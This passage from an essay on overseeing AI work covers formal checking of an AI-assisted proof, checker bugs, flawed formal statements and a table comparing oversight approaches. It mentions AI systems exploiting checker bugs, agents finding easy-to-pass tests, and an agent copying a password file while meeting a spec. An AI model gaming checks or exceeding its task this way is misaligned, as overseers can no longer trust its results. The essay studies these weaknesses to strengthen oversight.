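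On November 25, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed all checks. Rubinstein is also writing an account for human readers, with the help of AI models. The November 22 draft is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the theorem was true while they were still working out why. The situation was the same with AlphaGo's 37th move, except that the proof could be checked conclusively.

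### What the machine can't check

An AI system trained to satisfy a checker might exploit a bug in it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's core checking program and in other checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone had asked it to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug, and by building checkers that come with a proof of correctness. Two of the checkers with such a proof accepted the Riemann proof. Adding checkers in these ways is a stronger defense than adding human evaluators, who often make the same mistakes as each other.

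The formal statement is a more serious weakness. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of a project for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. But if a mistake made a statement too easy to prove, the checker would accept the proof, and people might believe that a much harder theorem was true.

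A proof can also be correct but establish something other than the main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

Statements also differ greatly in how much people have to read to check them. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. For a result like this, it matters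 whether the definitions, rather than the proof, fall within the competence region.

Outside mathematics, writing a statement is often hard. Even for sorting a list, if the statement requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. An optimizer will find such gaps, just as Farquhar and colleagues' agents found tests that were easy to pass. Even a complete statement about sorting wouldn't forbid the agent from copying a password file along the way. For goals such as giving good advice or writing a fair summary, nobody knows how to write a statement that a machine could check.

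### Comparing the alternatives

| Approach | What the developer needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep behavior inside the region | A way to tell what evaluators can judge | Good strategies that look strange |
| Teach the evaluator | Examples known to be good, and behavior regular enough to learn | Very unnatural behavior, situations unlike the examples, and lessons that only increase trust |
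| Correct for the evaluator's beliefs | A model of what the evaluator believed, and problems that people sometimes notice | Problems that nobody ever notices, and wrong guesses about beliefs |
| Check the result by machine | An exact statement of the goal | Statements that are wrong or incomplete, and goals that nobody can state |

The three alternatives to staying inside the region all depend on some source of truth besides the evaluator's opinion of the behavior. Teaching requires knowing which examples are good, using a belief model requires knowing what really happened, and machine checking requires a correct statement of what to check. In Go, the rules were that source. When a developer has such a source, machine checking is the most dependable option because it works however strange the behavior is, and it has succeeded on a very hard problem. Small experiments support teaching, while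 belief models so far have only theoretical support.

Many tasks have such a source for only some of their parts, so a developer may need to combine approaches. For the billing program in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, a machine could check that refunds cancel charges, and the agent could then write the calculation in any way. A person would still have to judge whether the list of such rules is complete and whether the agent should have changed any other files. On those parts, the agent would have to work in a way that the person can follow.
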